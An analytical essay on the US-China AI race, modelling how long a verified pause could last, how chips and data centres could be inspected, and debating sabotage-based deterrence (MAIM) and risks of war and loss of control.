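Changing the gap between competitors can raise or lower the risk, but in the models that include enmity, more enmity never lowers it. Reducing the harm a state expects from coming second is therefore a more reliable way to make a race safer than widening or narrowing the lead. A credible promise to share AI's benefits, or not to use a lead for coercion, would reduce that expected harm.

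| Condition | Effect of a narrower gap on risk | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The best performer always wins, and only its system can cause a disaster | Raises it, because the leader can afford less care | Armstrong and colleagues |
| A small lead decides little | Still raises it, but less steeply | Emery and colleagues |
| The follower is weak or only moderately hostile | Raises it, because a second state starts to deploy | Stafford and colleagues |
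| The follower is capable and very hostile | Lowers it, because the follower no longer has to gamble | Stafford and colleagues |
| The hazard is low compared with the profits from racing | Makes little difference, since both firms race anyway | Fudenberg and Koh |
| The hazard is higher, and rivals can see each other's progress | Can lower it, because level firms may pace together | Fudenberg and Koh |
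| States fear defeat more than loss of control | Raises it, because each tries to get there first | Roussel and colleagues |
| States fear loss of control far more than defeat | Makes little difference, since both pause | Roussel and colleagues |
| The player behind reacts to its position | May lower it, on weak exploratory evidence | Fernández Domingos and Han |

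## How long a verified pause could last between near-equal rivals

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two competitors can hold back together only if each finds out soon enough when the other cheats. To do that, the United States and China would each need a way to verify that the other was keeping an agreement. The time available to detect cheating would probably shrink as a pause went on, and it would be short from the start if the two countries were nearly equal.

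### What inspectors would check

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which came out in July 2026, sets out a detailed proposal called Plan A. The group describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the two governments reach a deal in 2029 and then develop AI at a common, limited pace. They pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side would check three things:

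- Chips. Both countries declare where their AI chips are. Only a few factories make new ones, so inspectors there can follow each shipment. They trace older chips through the makers' sales records.
- Data centres. Nearly all chips move to licensed sites that the other country's auditors can enter.
- Training. Developers train models only at those sites and keep records that auditors can check against what the chips did.

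Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the plan's text, reports that the team behind the plan thinks the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Out of a million H100s, the missing 1.5% would be 15,000, or twenty times the threshold for the American rule on remote access. The team calculates that a secret project with so few chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. However, *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

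### Why states refuse inspections

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the real obstacle to arms control is what inspections reveal besides cheating. Agreements are usually said to be rare because states fear cheating, but a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect it. Sometimes, though, any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal enough to make the inspected state easier to defeat.

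Suppose a country gains 10 by cheating successfully and loses 30 if its rival catches it. It will comply if the chance of getting caught is above 25%. Counting chips from outside gives only a 10% chance. Full access to data centres raises the chance to 60%, but the country would lose 15 through exposed secrets. If the agreement is worth only 12 to that country, it will refuse full access, and its rival will refuse to rely on chip counts alone.

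Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three very different periods, whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside the other's territory.

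AI looks hard to verify because a data centre may hold model weights, training methods and customers' private data, and may also serve the armed forces. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that states also don't want to limit valuable civilian uses of a technology. Switching off every large data centre would be fairly easy to check but enormously expensive. Plan A keeps the chips working for customers, so inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

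### Why a follower six months behind needs a year

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time a country would have to respond if its rival secretly broke a pause. The calculation starts with the catch-up time, $T^*$, the time the follower needs to match a leader that has stopped.

The follower advances through its own research, at speed $a$, and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up the leader's knowledge. Diffusion closes a share $\delta$ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is $G_0$ when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

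$$T^*=\frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}, \qquad u=\frac{\delta G_0}{a}$$

Here $u$ is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at that moment.

Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower, six months behind, has been keeping pace with the leader. It then advances about 17 points a month. If it would take 12 months to catch up once the leader stops, $\delta$ is about 13%, so diffusion initially supplies 13 of those monthly points and research the other 3 or 4. As the gap shrinks, the follower has less left to copy, so it closes 69 points in the first six months and needs another six to close the last 31.

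The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are both judgements by the AI Futures Project. Together they imply that about 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, a share nobody has measured directly. If the lag were eight months and the catch-up time still 12, the share would be 58%.

In this scenario the leader could pause alone for up to 12 months before the follower overtook it. Pausing for the full 12 months would cut the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A mutual pause could last longer, and joint safety research would cut the chance to 7% after 24 months and about 2% after 36. But these figures assume that the first country to finish developing expert-level AI somehow ends the danger from the other country's programme. If the follower also finishes its programme, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month mutual pause is 79%.

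### When both sides would keep the agreement

Gan's main example gives both governments the same interests. Survival is worth 1, and full strategic control is worth another 4. The two countries would split that 4 equally if they raced. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI reduces a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

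| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It advances in secret and succeeds | $0.8\times(1+4)-0.8$ | 3.2 |
| Both pause | $0.9\times(1+2)-0.2$ | 2.5 |
| Both race | $0.6\times(1+2)-0.8$ | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | $0.8\times1-0.2$ | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. With monitoring, a country that discovers its rival's secret advance in time can restart its own programme, and both end up with 1.0. If the chance of timely discovery is $p$, the expected payoff from cheating is $3.2(1-p)+1.0p$. Once $p$ reaches 32%, cheating is no better than pausing, which yields 2.5.

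To reach that probability, a country needs both good monitoring and enough time. Let $m$ be the rate, in findings per month, at which monitoring would uncover a secret advance, and $w$ the number of months in which a response would still help. The chance of finding the advance in time is $1-e^{-mw}$, which reaches 32% when $mw=0.383$.

Monitoring costs each country $27m$ in the example. Neither will pay more than 1.5, the difference between pausing together and racing, so $m$ can't exceed $1.5/27=0.0556$. The agreement is therefore possible only if

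$$w\geq\frac{0.383}{0.0556}\approx6.89\text{ months}$$

If countries have less time than this, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

The 32% requirement is weak protection, because an attempt to cheat would still succeed 68% of the time. It works only if both governments calculate as the model assumes. Real governments would probably demand better odds before stopping work on a technology they thought could decide their future. A government that insisted on a 90% chance of catching its rival within 12 months would need $m$ to be 0.19, more than three times the level either country would accept.

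### Why growing compute ends the agreement

At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months to discover that the follower is cheating. This time shrinks because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts to cheat a year into the pause faces the same gap as at the start but can do its own research twice as fast.

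| Months into the pause | Time to catch up, months | Monitoring needed, $m$ | Value of pausing after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both governments would rather race, which has a value of 1.0, even though the leader's visible advantage hasn't changed. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after discovering the cheating, support for the pause ends at month 10.9.

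Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months. The comparison with Gan's game is somewhat unfair to Plan A, because a cheat in that game secretly runs its whole national programme. If inspectors had located 98.5% of the chips, a secret project would have only 1.5% of the follower's compute, and the follower's own research would run at about an eighth of its normal speed. The catch-up formula, with compute held constant, gives a catch-up time of about 26 months instead of 12. That is still much less than 60 months, although the estimate generously assumes that a tiny project could copy as fast as a national one.

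Plan A deliberately slows the improvement of algorithms and gets most of its progress from more compute, which shortens the catch-up time. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed heavily restricting the supply of compute instead and letting algorithms continue to improve, but more slowly. In Gan's model, freezing compute would keep the catch-up time constant. Chip production would then be one of the most important terms of a long pause, though better algorithms could also shorten the catch-up time.

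### When the rivals are closer

The main example has a follower with little research capacity of its own. The table shows what happens when the two countries become more alike, with the cost of monitoring unchanged:

| Follower's position | Time to respond at the start, months | Last month the pause has support |
|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, research at 13% of the leader's speed | 12.0 | 18.9 |
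| Six months behind, research at 27% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Six months behind, research at 42% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Six months behind, equal compute and no diffusion | 4.4 | Never |
| Level, and a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never |
| Level, and a 9-month lead is decisive | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Level, and an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, less than its six-month lag, because it has more chips than the leader had at the same stage. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example ($12/4.4$). Neither country would accept that much, so the agreement never starts. For it to start with such a follower, the leader would have to be at least 11.6 months ahead.

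China's own research may be stronger than the main example assumes. The example's research speed of 13% corresponds, by the square-root rule, to 1.7% of the leader's compute. Astral Codex Ten earlier estimated a tenfold American advantage, which would give China 10% of American compute and about 32% of the research speed. The pause would then lose support between month 2.5 and month 8.

If the two countries are exactly level, any secret progress puts the one that cheats ahead at once. If even the smallest lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can stop a cheating country from gaining a decisive lead. The outcome therefore depends on how large a lead one country would need to dominate the other, which Gan measures in months of full-speed progress. A pause can start only if the lead needed is at least 6.89 months. Small leads are seldom decisive today, but they could be if AI greatly sped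 up AI research.

Equality also helps a pause last longer. If a race would give the leader 60% of the control instead of 50%, support for the pause ends at month 2.9, because the follower gains less from an agreement that preserves its weaker position but could still win everything through a successful secret advance. This supports the parity view, but rivals with nearly equal abilities have less time to catch each other cheating. Gan treats the two effects separately, so the model doesn't establish which would matter more as the American lead shrinks.

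### Cheaper monitoring and shared safety work

Halving the cost of monitoring halves the time each country needs to respond, to 3.45 months, and keeps the 36-month pause supportable through month 31.8. After that, the leader would restart on schedule before a country that cheated could catch up. Doubling the cost makes the pause impossible from the first day. If the rivals are six months apart and have equal compute, the cheaper monitoring makes an agreement possible, but the agreement would last only about five months by Gan's formula.

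An agreement can also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research and let each check the other's work. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the 10% risk in the example raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring, so support for the pause lasts until month 25.5.

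In the model by Stafford and colleagues, making a technology safer could encourage states to race. Gan avoids that problem by assuming that only countries that keep the agreement benefit from the extra safety. That assumption is generous, because a government that broke the agreement would still know whatever its scientists had learned during the pause.

### Acting without an agreement

Some safety rules reduce risk when a country has no rival but increase it when there is one. Gan tests a cap on the leader's monthly risk, which slows development whenever the risk gets too high. The cap cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% if the follower is ignored, but raises the global chance from 80% to 97% when the follower is racing. Making researchers use older AI models has a similar effect, lowering the domestic chance to 68% but raising the global one to 87%.

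Both rules cause most of their delay late in development, when models are most capable. The follower then catches up with equally dangerous systems and less safety knowledge. A rule that fixes research at 5% of the leader's compute and safety at 25% spreads the delay more evenly and cuts the global chance to 41%. The results count more against badly timed rules than against acting alone. They also depend on the assumption that the follower races at the same speed and with the same care whatever the leader does.

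A leader could instead try to slow the follower, with chip controls that hold back its research or tighter security that reduces diffusion:

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time, months | Global risk if the leader pauses alone for as long as it can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 | 24% |
| Research is 25% slower | 13.5 | 24% |
| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 | 18% |

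Halving diffusion looks best here mainly because it is a bigger change. In the simple formula, cutting either diffusion or the follower's research speed by 10% adds about 0.6 months, and halving either adds a little over four. Research may be harder to slow, though. If its speed depends on the square root of compute, halving it means taking away three quarters of the follower's chips. Slowing diffusion through better security at American companies could be easier, and it would not require Chinese consent or restrict Chinese purchases.

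### How far to trust the dates

Month 18.9 depends on assumed inputs, so it is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Gan, the paper's only author, says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. The monitoring cost is also an assumption, and the game leaves out false alarms. Gan used Claude to help derive the algebra and write the code, then checked the output. Even when the agreement is possible, racing remains an equilibrium, so two governments that expect each other to race will do so.

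The dates depend heavily on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. The example uses a 40% risk, but Gan's simulation uses 80%. At that level, the leader would rather let the follower win than restart, so its threat to restart has no deterrent effect. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race safe enough, and support for the pause ends at month 10.4. In a scenario where a race carries a 28% risk, the agreement has so little value that support ends almost immediately.

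Gan also assumes that the follower wins something important as soon as it passes the paused leader. In the simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months still reaches the final stage of development first. If reaching that stage first were all that mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat. The finding that more compute shortens the time to respond is much more reliable than any particular estimate in months, because it depends only on the follower's research speeding up with more chips.

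Researchers also disagree about the cost of monitoring. At the start of Gan's example, it uses up more than half of the gain from cooperating. Coe and Vaynman treat the expense of inspections as negligible and worry about the secrets that inspections expose, which Gan leaves out. Plan A's estimates support Coe and Vaynman on the expense. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1% to 1% more. If that is right, the main obstacle is the exposure of secrets, and the most useful tools would be those that let a country prove what its chips are doing without revealing how its models work.

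### Verification tools in 2026

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them into data centres. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the things states can check now or in the near future include where compute is located and how it is divided between training and use.

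Checking the work itself will take longer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing specialised hardware. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for Plan A is one to two years away. Researchers are working on two main methods, neither of which requires a country to trust its rival's chips.

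One way to verify a pause is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips that train a model together have to share large updates, while chips that answer users mostly send text. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter update would take about 28 hours over a connection limited to 10 million bytes a second. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits distinguished training from ordinary use. Another team, Amodo, has built a prototype limiter. However, developers are learning to train models with much less communication, which weakens this method.

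The other method is a network tap, a device on the cables that carry data in and out of a cluster. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose that taps record a hash of all this traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor can later pick some of the records, and the owner must send the matching data to a secure facility that repeats the computation, so the auditor never has to see the data.

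Random checks keep the work manageable. If auditors recheck one record in a thousand, a country that falsifies 5,000 records has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection. The design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* uses such sampling and treats business secrets and customer data as confidential. This should ease the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, at least for commercial data centres. The design would not find undeclared chips, and armed forces may still refuse to allow any foreign device on their networks.

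Both methods are still at an early stage. Cankaya wrote in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers had mostly agreed on a minimum workable system but had not yet published the details. Another Cankaya post, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists unsolved engineering problems, such as whether splitting an optical signal leaves it too weak to use and whether factories could make enough taps that handle the traffic. It calls for pilots, starting with data centres that only run finished models.

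### A shrinking chance to build them

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies several developments that would be difficult or almost impossible to reverse:

- Chips spread. Most AI computing power now sits in a few large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing, and smuggled chips leave few records.
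- Algorithms improve. Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls range from threefold to 60-fold a year. Treaties would have to cover smaller and smaller clusters.
- Somebody trains a dangerous model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a trillion bytes, so they fit on one drive, and a few chips can run a model that took many thousands to train. Nobody knows how to prove the deletion of every copy.

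Political obstacles, such as a government's refusal to admit inspectors, are easier to reverse. A crisis might change a president's mind within weeks, but engineers couldn't design, test and install reliable equipment that quickly. Barnett therefore wants governments to develop the equipment now and make it able to withstand attacks by other states. He also recommends putting location trackers in new chips and having small customers rent computing power instead of buying chips.

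The American rule on remote access partly works against that last recommendation. It should give Washington better records of who uses large data centres, but it also gives Chinese companies that can't rent chips more reason to smuggle them or buy Chinese ones.

Barnett doesn't say when it will be too late, and he admits that nobody currently can. But most of his measures are far less burdensome than a pause and don't commit anyone to one, so they are worth taking even if the chance of needing them is fairly small. Waiting also makes a treaty harder to enforce. At the slowest of those estimated rates, a treaty starting in 2029, as Plan A's does, would have to control clusters 27 times smaller than one starting in 2026 would to prevent the same model from being trained.

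## Military advantage, sabotage threats and deterrence

In Gan's model, a government that catches its rival breaking a pause restarts its own AI programme. It could also try to disable the rival's programme. Whether it would take that risk depends on how much it expects advanced AI to help the rival's armed forces.

### What armed forces use AI for

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon that put speed first. He wanted the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of public release, and he judged that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. One of his projects is for AI agents that help manage battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Another aims to turn intelligence about an enemy's technology into new weapons within hours instead of years.

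Chinese strategists see "intelligentized" warfare as the stage after mechanised and networked warfare. They expect swarms of cheap drones, attacks on the networks that connect an enemy's forces, and software that helps commanders decide faster. Such software particularly appeals to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which has not fought a major war since 1979 and whose officers have little experience of commanding in battle. Some PLA writers think combat will eventually move too fast for people to direct.

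Much of this is still a hope:

| Use | In service | Mostly hoped for |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Software that sorts drone video and satellite images | One reliable picture of the battlefield from every sensor |
| Targeting | Systems that suggest and track targets | Finding submarines and mobile missiles well enough to disarm a nuclear power |
| Autonomous weapons | Missiles and drones that can find a target by themselves late in flight | Swarms of thousands that coordinate among themselves |
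| Cyber operations | Models that help people find software flaws | Attacks that disable a great power's military networks |
| Command support | Tools for summarising, drafting and planning | Agents that run much of a campaign |

The best public evidence of AI's effect in combat comes from the American war with Iran in 2026. Court filings showed that the Pentagon had used a version of SpaceXAI's Grok model in its Maven targeting system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the system supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. But American forces ran very large air campaigns before they had AI, and Stanley's figures don't separate the software's contribution from that of the aircraft and staff.

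There is less evidence about China. It paraded uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground robots in September 2025, and its military issued tenders that year for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The parade and tenders are better evidence of what the military wants than of whether the systems work.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has also tested how far a company can restrict a government's military use of AI. After reports that American forces had used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, the two disagreed over Anthropic's limits on military use of the model. The Pentagon ended a $200 million contract and tried to label the company a supply-chain risk, but a federal judge blocked the label in March 2026. Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI were already supplying models to the Pentagon, so Anthropic's limits probably did little to restrict the armed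 forces.

### When an AI lead would be decisive

No current military use of AI would let one great power overpower another. To do that, a state would have to prevent nuclear retaliation. AI might help it locate hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that works. But China has roughly 600 warheads, so an attacker that destroyed or intercepted 99% of them would still be hit by six. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence designed them. Other scholars expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

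To be decisive, a lead in AI models also has to become a lead in weapons. Suppose each country needs three years to build a missile defence after its AI has designed one. A leader eight months ahead will finish eight months earlier, but its rival will have had most of the three years to watch the construction and build more missiles. An AI lead is therefore more likely to be decisive if AI also shortens production, or if the leader can attack using software alone, for example by disabling an enemy's command systems.

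Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think the greatest advantage would come from developing and fielding new weapons faster than a rival can, more than from any particular superweapon. This speed could defeat countermeasures that would work against each weapon separately, but it requires a much larger lead in AI than the United States has today.

### Why a state might attack first

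A state that expects to become weaker may prefer to fight now. Suppose that today it would win 50% of what is in dispute, but in two years only 20%, and that its losses from a war would equal 10% of what is in dispute. Fighting now is then worth 40% and waiting is worth 20%. The rising state's promise of restraint would be hard to believe, for the reasons Patell and Guest give.

Nuclear weapons greatly raise the cost of such an attack. Let $x$ be the chance that a rival's AI project ends in domination, $s$ the chance that an attack would prevent this, and $n$ the chance that the attack would lead to nuclear war. If domination and nuclear war are equally bad, and the attack has no other costs, it makes sense only when

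$$s\,x > n$$

In the earlier example about promises of restraint, Beijing put the risk of American domination at 5%. An attack with a 50% chance of preventing it would make sense only if the chance of nuclear war were below 2.5%, and few governments could be that confident. But if Chinese spies reported that American AI was already improving itself rapidly, Beijing might raise its estimate of the risk of domination to 40%. It could then accept a nuclear risk of up to 20%.

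Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival over AI. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage may not work, and a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless is hard to imagine. However, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take the same risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. An AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

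Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which the runners-up regularly attacked the leader. This is weak evidence of how real officials would act, because the game's designers had told the players that such AI was coming, and real officials would first have to believe it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed turning this temptation into a system of deterrence. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt used to run Google.) They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If the United States and China each expected the other to disable any project that might lead to dominance, neither would gain by starting one. The proposal has three main premises:

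- Visibility. Frontier AI needs huge data centres, and intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology.
- Vulnerability. Data centres are hard to hide or protect, security at most AI companies is weak, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.
- Controlled escalation. States would begin with limited, covert interference and move to more serious steps only if the rival carried on, which would give it chances to back down.

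Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state sabotages a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas Cold War deterrence depended on retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM therefore works even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They see it as a stopgap for some years, until states can set up a more verifiable arrangement.

### Where the red line would be

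Hendrycks's main example of a red line is fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute checks the plan against seven conditions for deterrence. He finds it weakest on the conditions about red lines. These require that a state cannot reach the dangerous capability without crossing the line, and that its rival can see when it crosses.

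States that wait until AI research is fully automated may be acting very late. Hendrycks and Khoja report Abecassis's worry that superintelligence could follow within days or weeks, but reply that most projections put the gap at months to years. The threshold is also hard to identify because AI takes over research gradually. If AI does 30% of the work in one quarter and 35% in the next, the increase in any single quarter doesn't look like a reason to attack.

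Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested this by shutting down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a blackout is obvious, whereas two governments could honestly disagree about whether AI research had become "fully" automated.

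MIRI proposes moving the line earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that frontier development needs. An earlier line would be much easier to monitor and would leave more time to respond. It would also make states give up benefits of AI sooner, so the proposal amounts to enforcing a broad limit on AI development.

### What spies could see

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that monitoring a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's designers admit. Satellite photos of a data centre don't show what its chips are being used to train. MIRI points out that even developers struggle to predict a new model's abilities, which can improve considerably after training.

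False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that China is secretly automating its research, and American spies would detect this 90% of the time. If they also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when nothing is happening, only about a third of their alarms would be real:

$$\frac{0.05\times0.9}{0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.1}\approx 32\%$$

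Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any superintelligence race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their plan includes inspections to improve it. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this reasoning circular, because a state can't make a believable threat over work it can't see, and it can't see the work until its rival lets inspectors in. The objection is weaker if states start with chips and large data centres, which they can partly watch from outside.

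### How much sabotage could achieve

Sabotage would probably delay a large AI project without stopping it. Developers can restore a saved version of a model, and computing power is spread over many sites with different equipment and owners. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both continued at a slower pace.

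Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, also argued that a state threatened with sabotage may as well continue its project, since stopping would also mean losing it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats should apply to especially dangerous methods, so that a state could keep the rest of its AI programme by avoiding those methods.

This gives the state something to lose, but perhaps not enough to deter it. Suppose its ordinary AI programme is worth 10 and dominance is worth 50. If it tries for dominance and its rival's sabotage succeeds, it ends up with nothing. The threat deters it only if sabotage succeeds more than 80% of the time. If sabotage only causes delays, states would have to threaten wider punishment, such as attacks outside the AI industry, which MIRI considers much more dangerous.

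Hendrycks and Khoja don't think MAIM has to prevent superintelligence to be useful. A state that kept pursuing superintelligence would have to spend money on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), two of Rendall's co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also treat a slowdown on both sides as an advantage, although they doubt that deterrence could halt progress permanently. Researchers under attack may become more secretive, though, and the extra months from a slowdown would do less for safety if they were spent guarding and repairing data centres.

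### From sabotage to war

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, one of Rehman's co-authors, again argues that the worst problem is that each country would have to threaten to start a war over ambiguous evidence, and would study the other's AI work with something close to paranoia. He also doubts the threat is believable, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

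Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They compare such sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But unlike China, Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. They argue more convincingly that governments would be tempted to sabotage a superintelligence project even if no one had proposed MAIM. If so, agreeing on warnings and limited first steps in advance would be safer than improvising in a crisis.

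Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation. This conflicts with preventing theft, because much of the security that keeps out thieves also keeps out saboteurs. In Gan's model, better security at American companies gave the United States more time for a pause, but under MAIM it would make enforcing the pause more violent.

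Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, is nearly the opposite of MAIM. Each country would promise not to attack the other's AI, while keeping its own AI competitive, improving its intelligence gathering, and dispersing and protecting its data centres. Hatz describes a related proposal in which states threaten to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly through many small steps, so that no single moment offers complete dominance. If he is right, his plan is clearly safer than MAIM. If AI advances suddenly, protected data centres would leave the weaker state with fewer ways to respond short of war.

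### The Manhattan trap

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence believe that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, rivals have a strong reason to interfere. If the American project leaked, China would keep pace by copying it. Security good enough to prevent leaks would give China more reason to attack, and concentrating the project in a few secure sites would make it an easier target.

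They see three ways in which an American project could avoid provoking an attack. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide the project, which is unlikely given its size. Or China might think it could win, which requires a very close race. In that case the United States would no longer have the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety work.

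Even without a war, the United States could lose control of the AI system, because a decisive advantage probably requires the kind of rapid improvement that makes control hardest. A company's managers or a few officials could also use the system to stage a coup and end the democracy that an American victory was meant to protect.

In the first of Katzke and Futerman's two numerical examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which would be as bad as losing control, so the United States goes ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it below 10% would reverse the decision, even if China might still cheat.

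In the second game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. To fit the trust dilemma they describe, a state that races alone must get 2 and the state it leaves behind must get 0. Their table reverses these two numbers, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did. With the corrected numbers, the stag hunt formula implies that a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. If the state left behind got −7 instead of 0, the threshold would be 50%.

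The argument is strong against the view that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful but easy to control. It is much weaker against a government that wants a modest, lasting lead in ordinary military AI, because such a government isn't relying on a decisive advantage and its rivals have less reason to attack.

### Losing, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues distinguish three risks of a race. The first is that the United States could lose, since at most one country can win. The second is war, which could result from fear of a shift in power or from miscalculation. For instance, both sides might expect to win because they judge AI differently, or one might enter a crisis unaware that the other had penetrated its networks. The third is that a race could tempt governments to let AI make nuclear launch decisions. Several states have given assurances against this, and Presidents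 Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt, however, that every nuclear power would observe such a limit.

The third risk is losing control of AI, which could endanger everyone, including the winner of the race. A race leaves less time for safety research and makes that research harder to share. It also gives the least cautious developer great influence. A 2020 survey found 72 projects working towards AGI in 37 countries, and some of the people running them dismissed safety concerns.

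A policy can reduce one of these risks while adding to another:

| American policy | Risk of losing | Risk of war | Risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race faster | Falls, unless China races in response | Rises | Rises |
| Pause alone | Rises | Probably falls | Falls in American projects, but not in Chinese ones |
| Threaten sabotage | Falls if the threat works | Rises if warnings are unclear | Falls if both sides slow down |
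| Share safety research | Changes little | May fall slightly | Falls |

Sharing safety research is the only one of the four without an obvious major drawback, and Rendall and colleagues recommend it. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI safety research may be harder to share, because some of it also makes models more useful, and in Stafford and colleagues' model, a safer technology can encourage states to race.

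### Does near-parity make deterrence steadier?

In ordinary times, a narrower American lead probably makes an attack less likely. Beijing's 5% risk in the earlier example assumed a 50% chance that America would be first to any decisive AI. With a wide American lead, that chance might be 90%, which would raise the total risk to 9%. A state that might win, or at least copy the winner quickly, has less reason to risk an attack.

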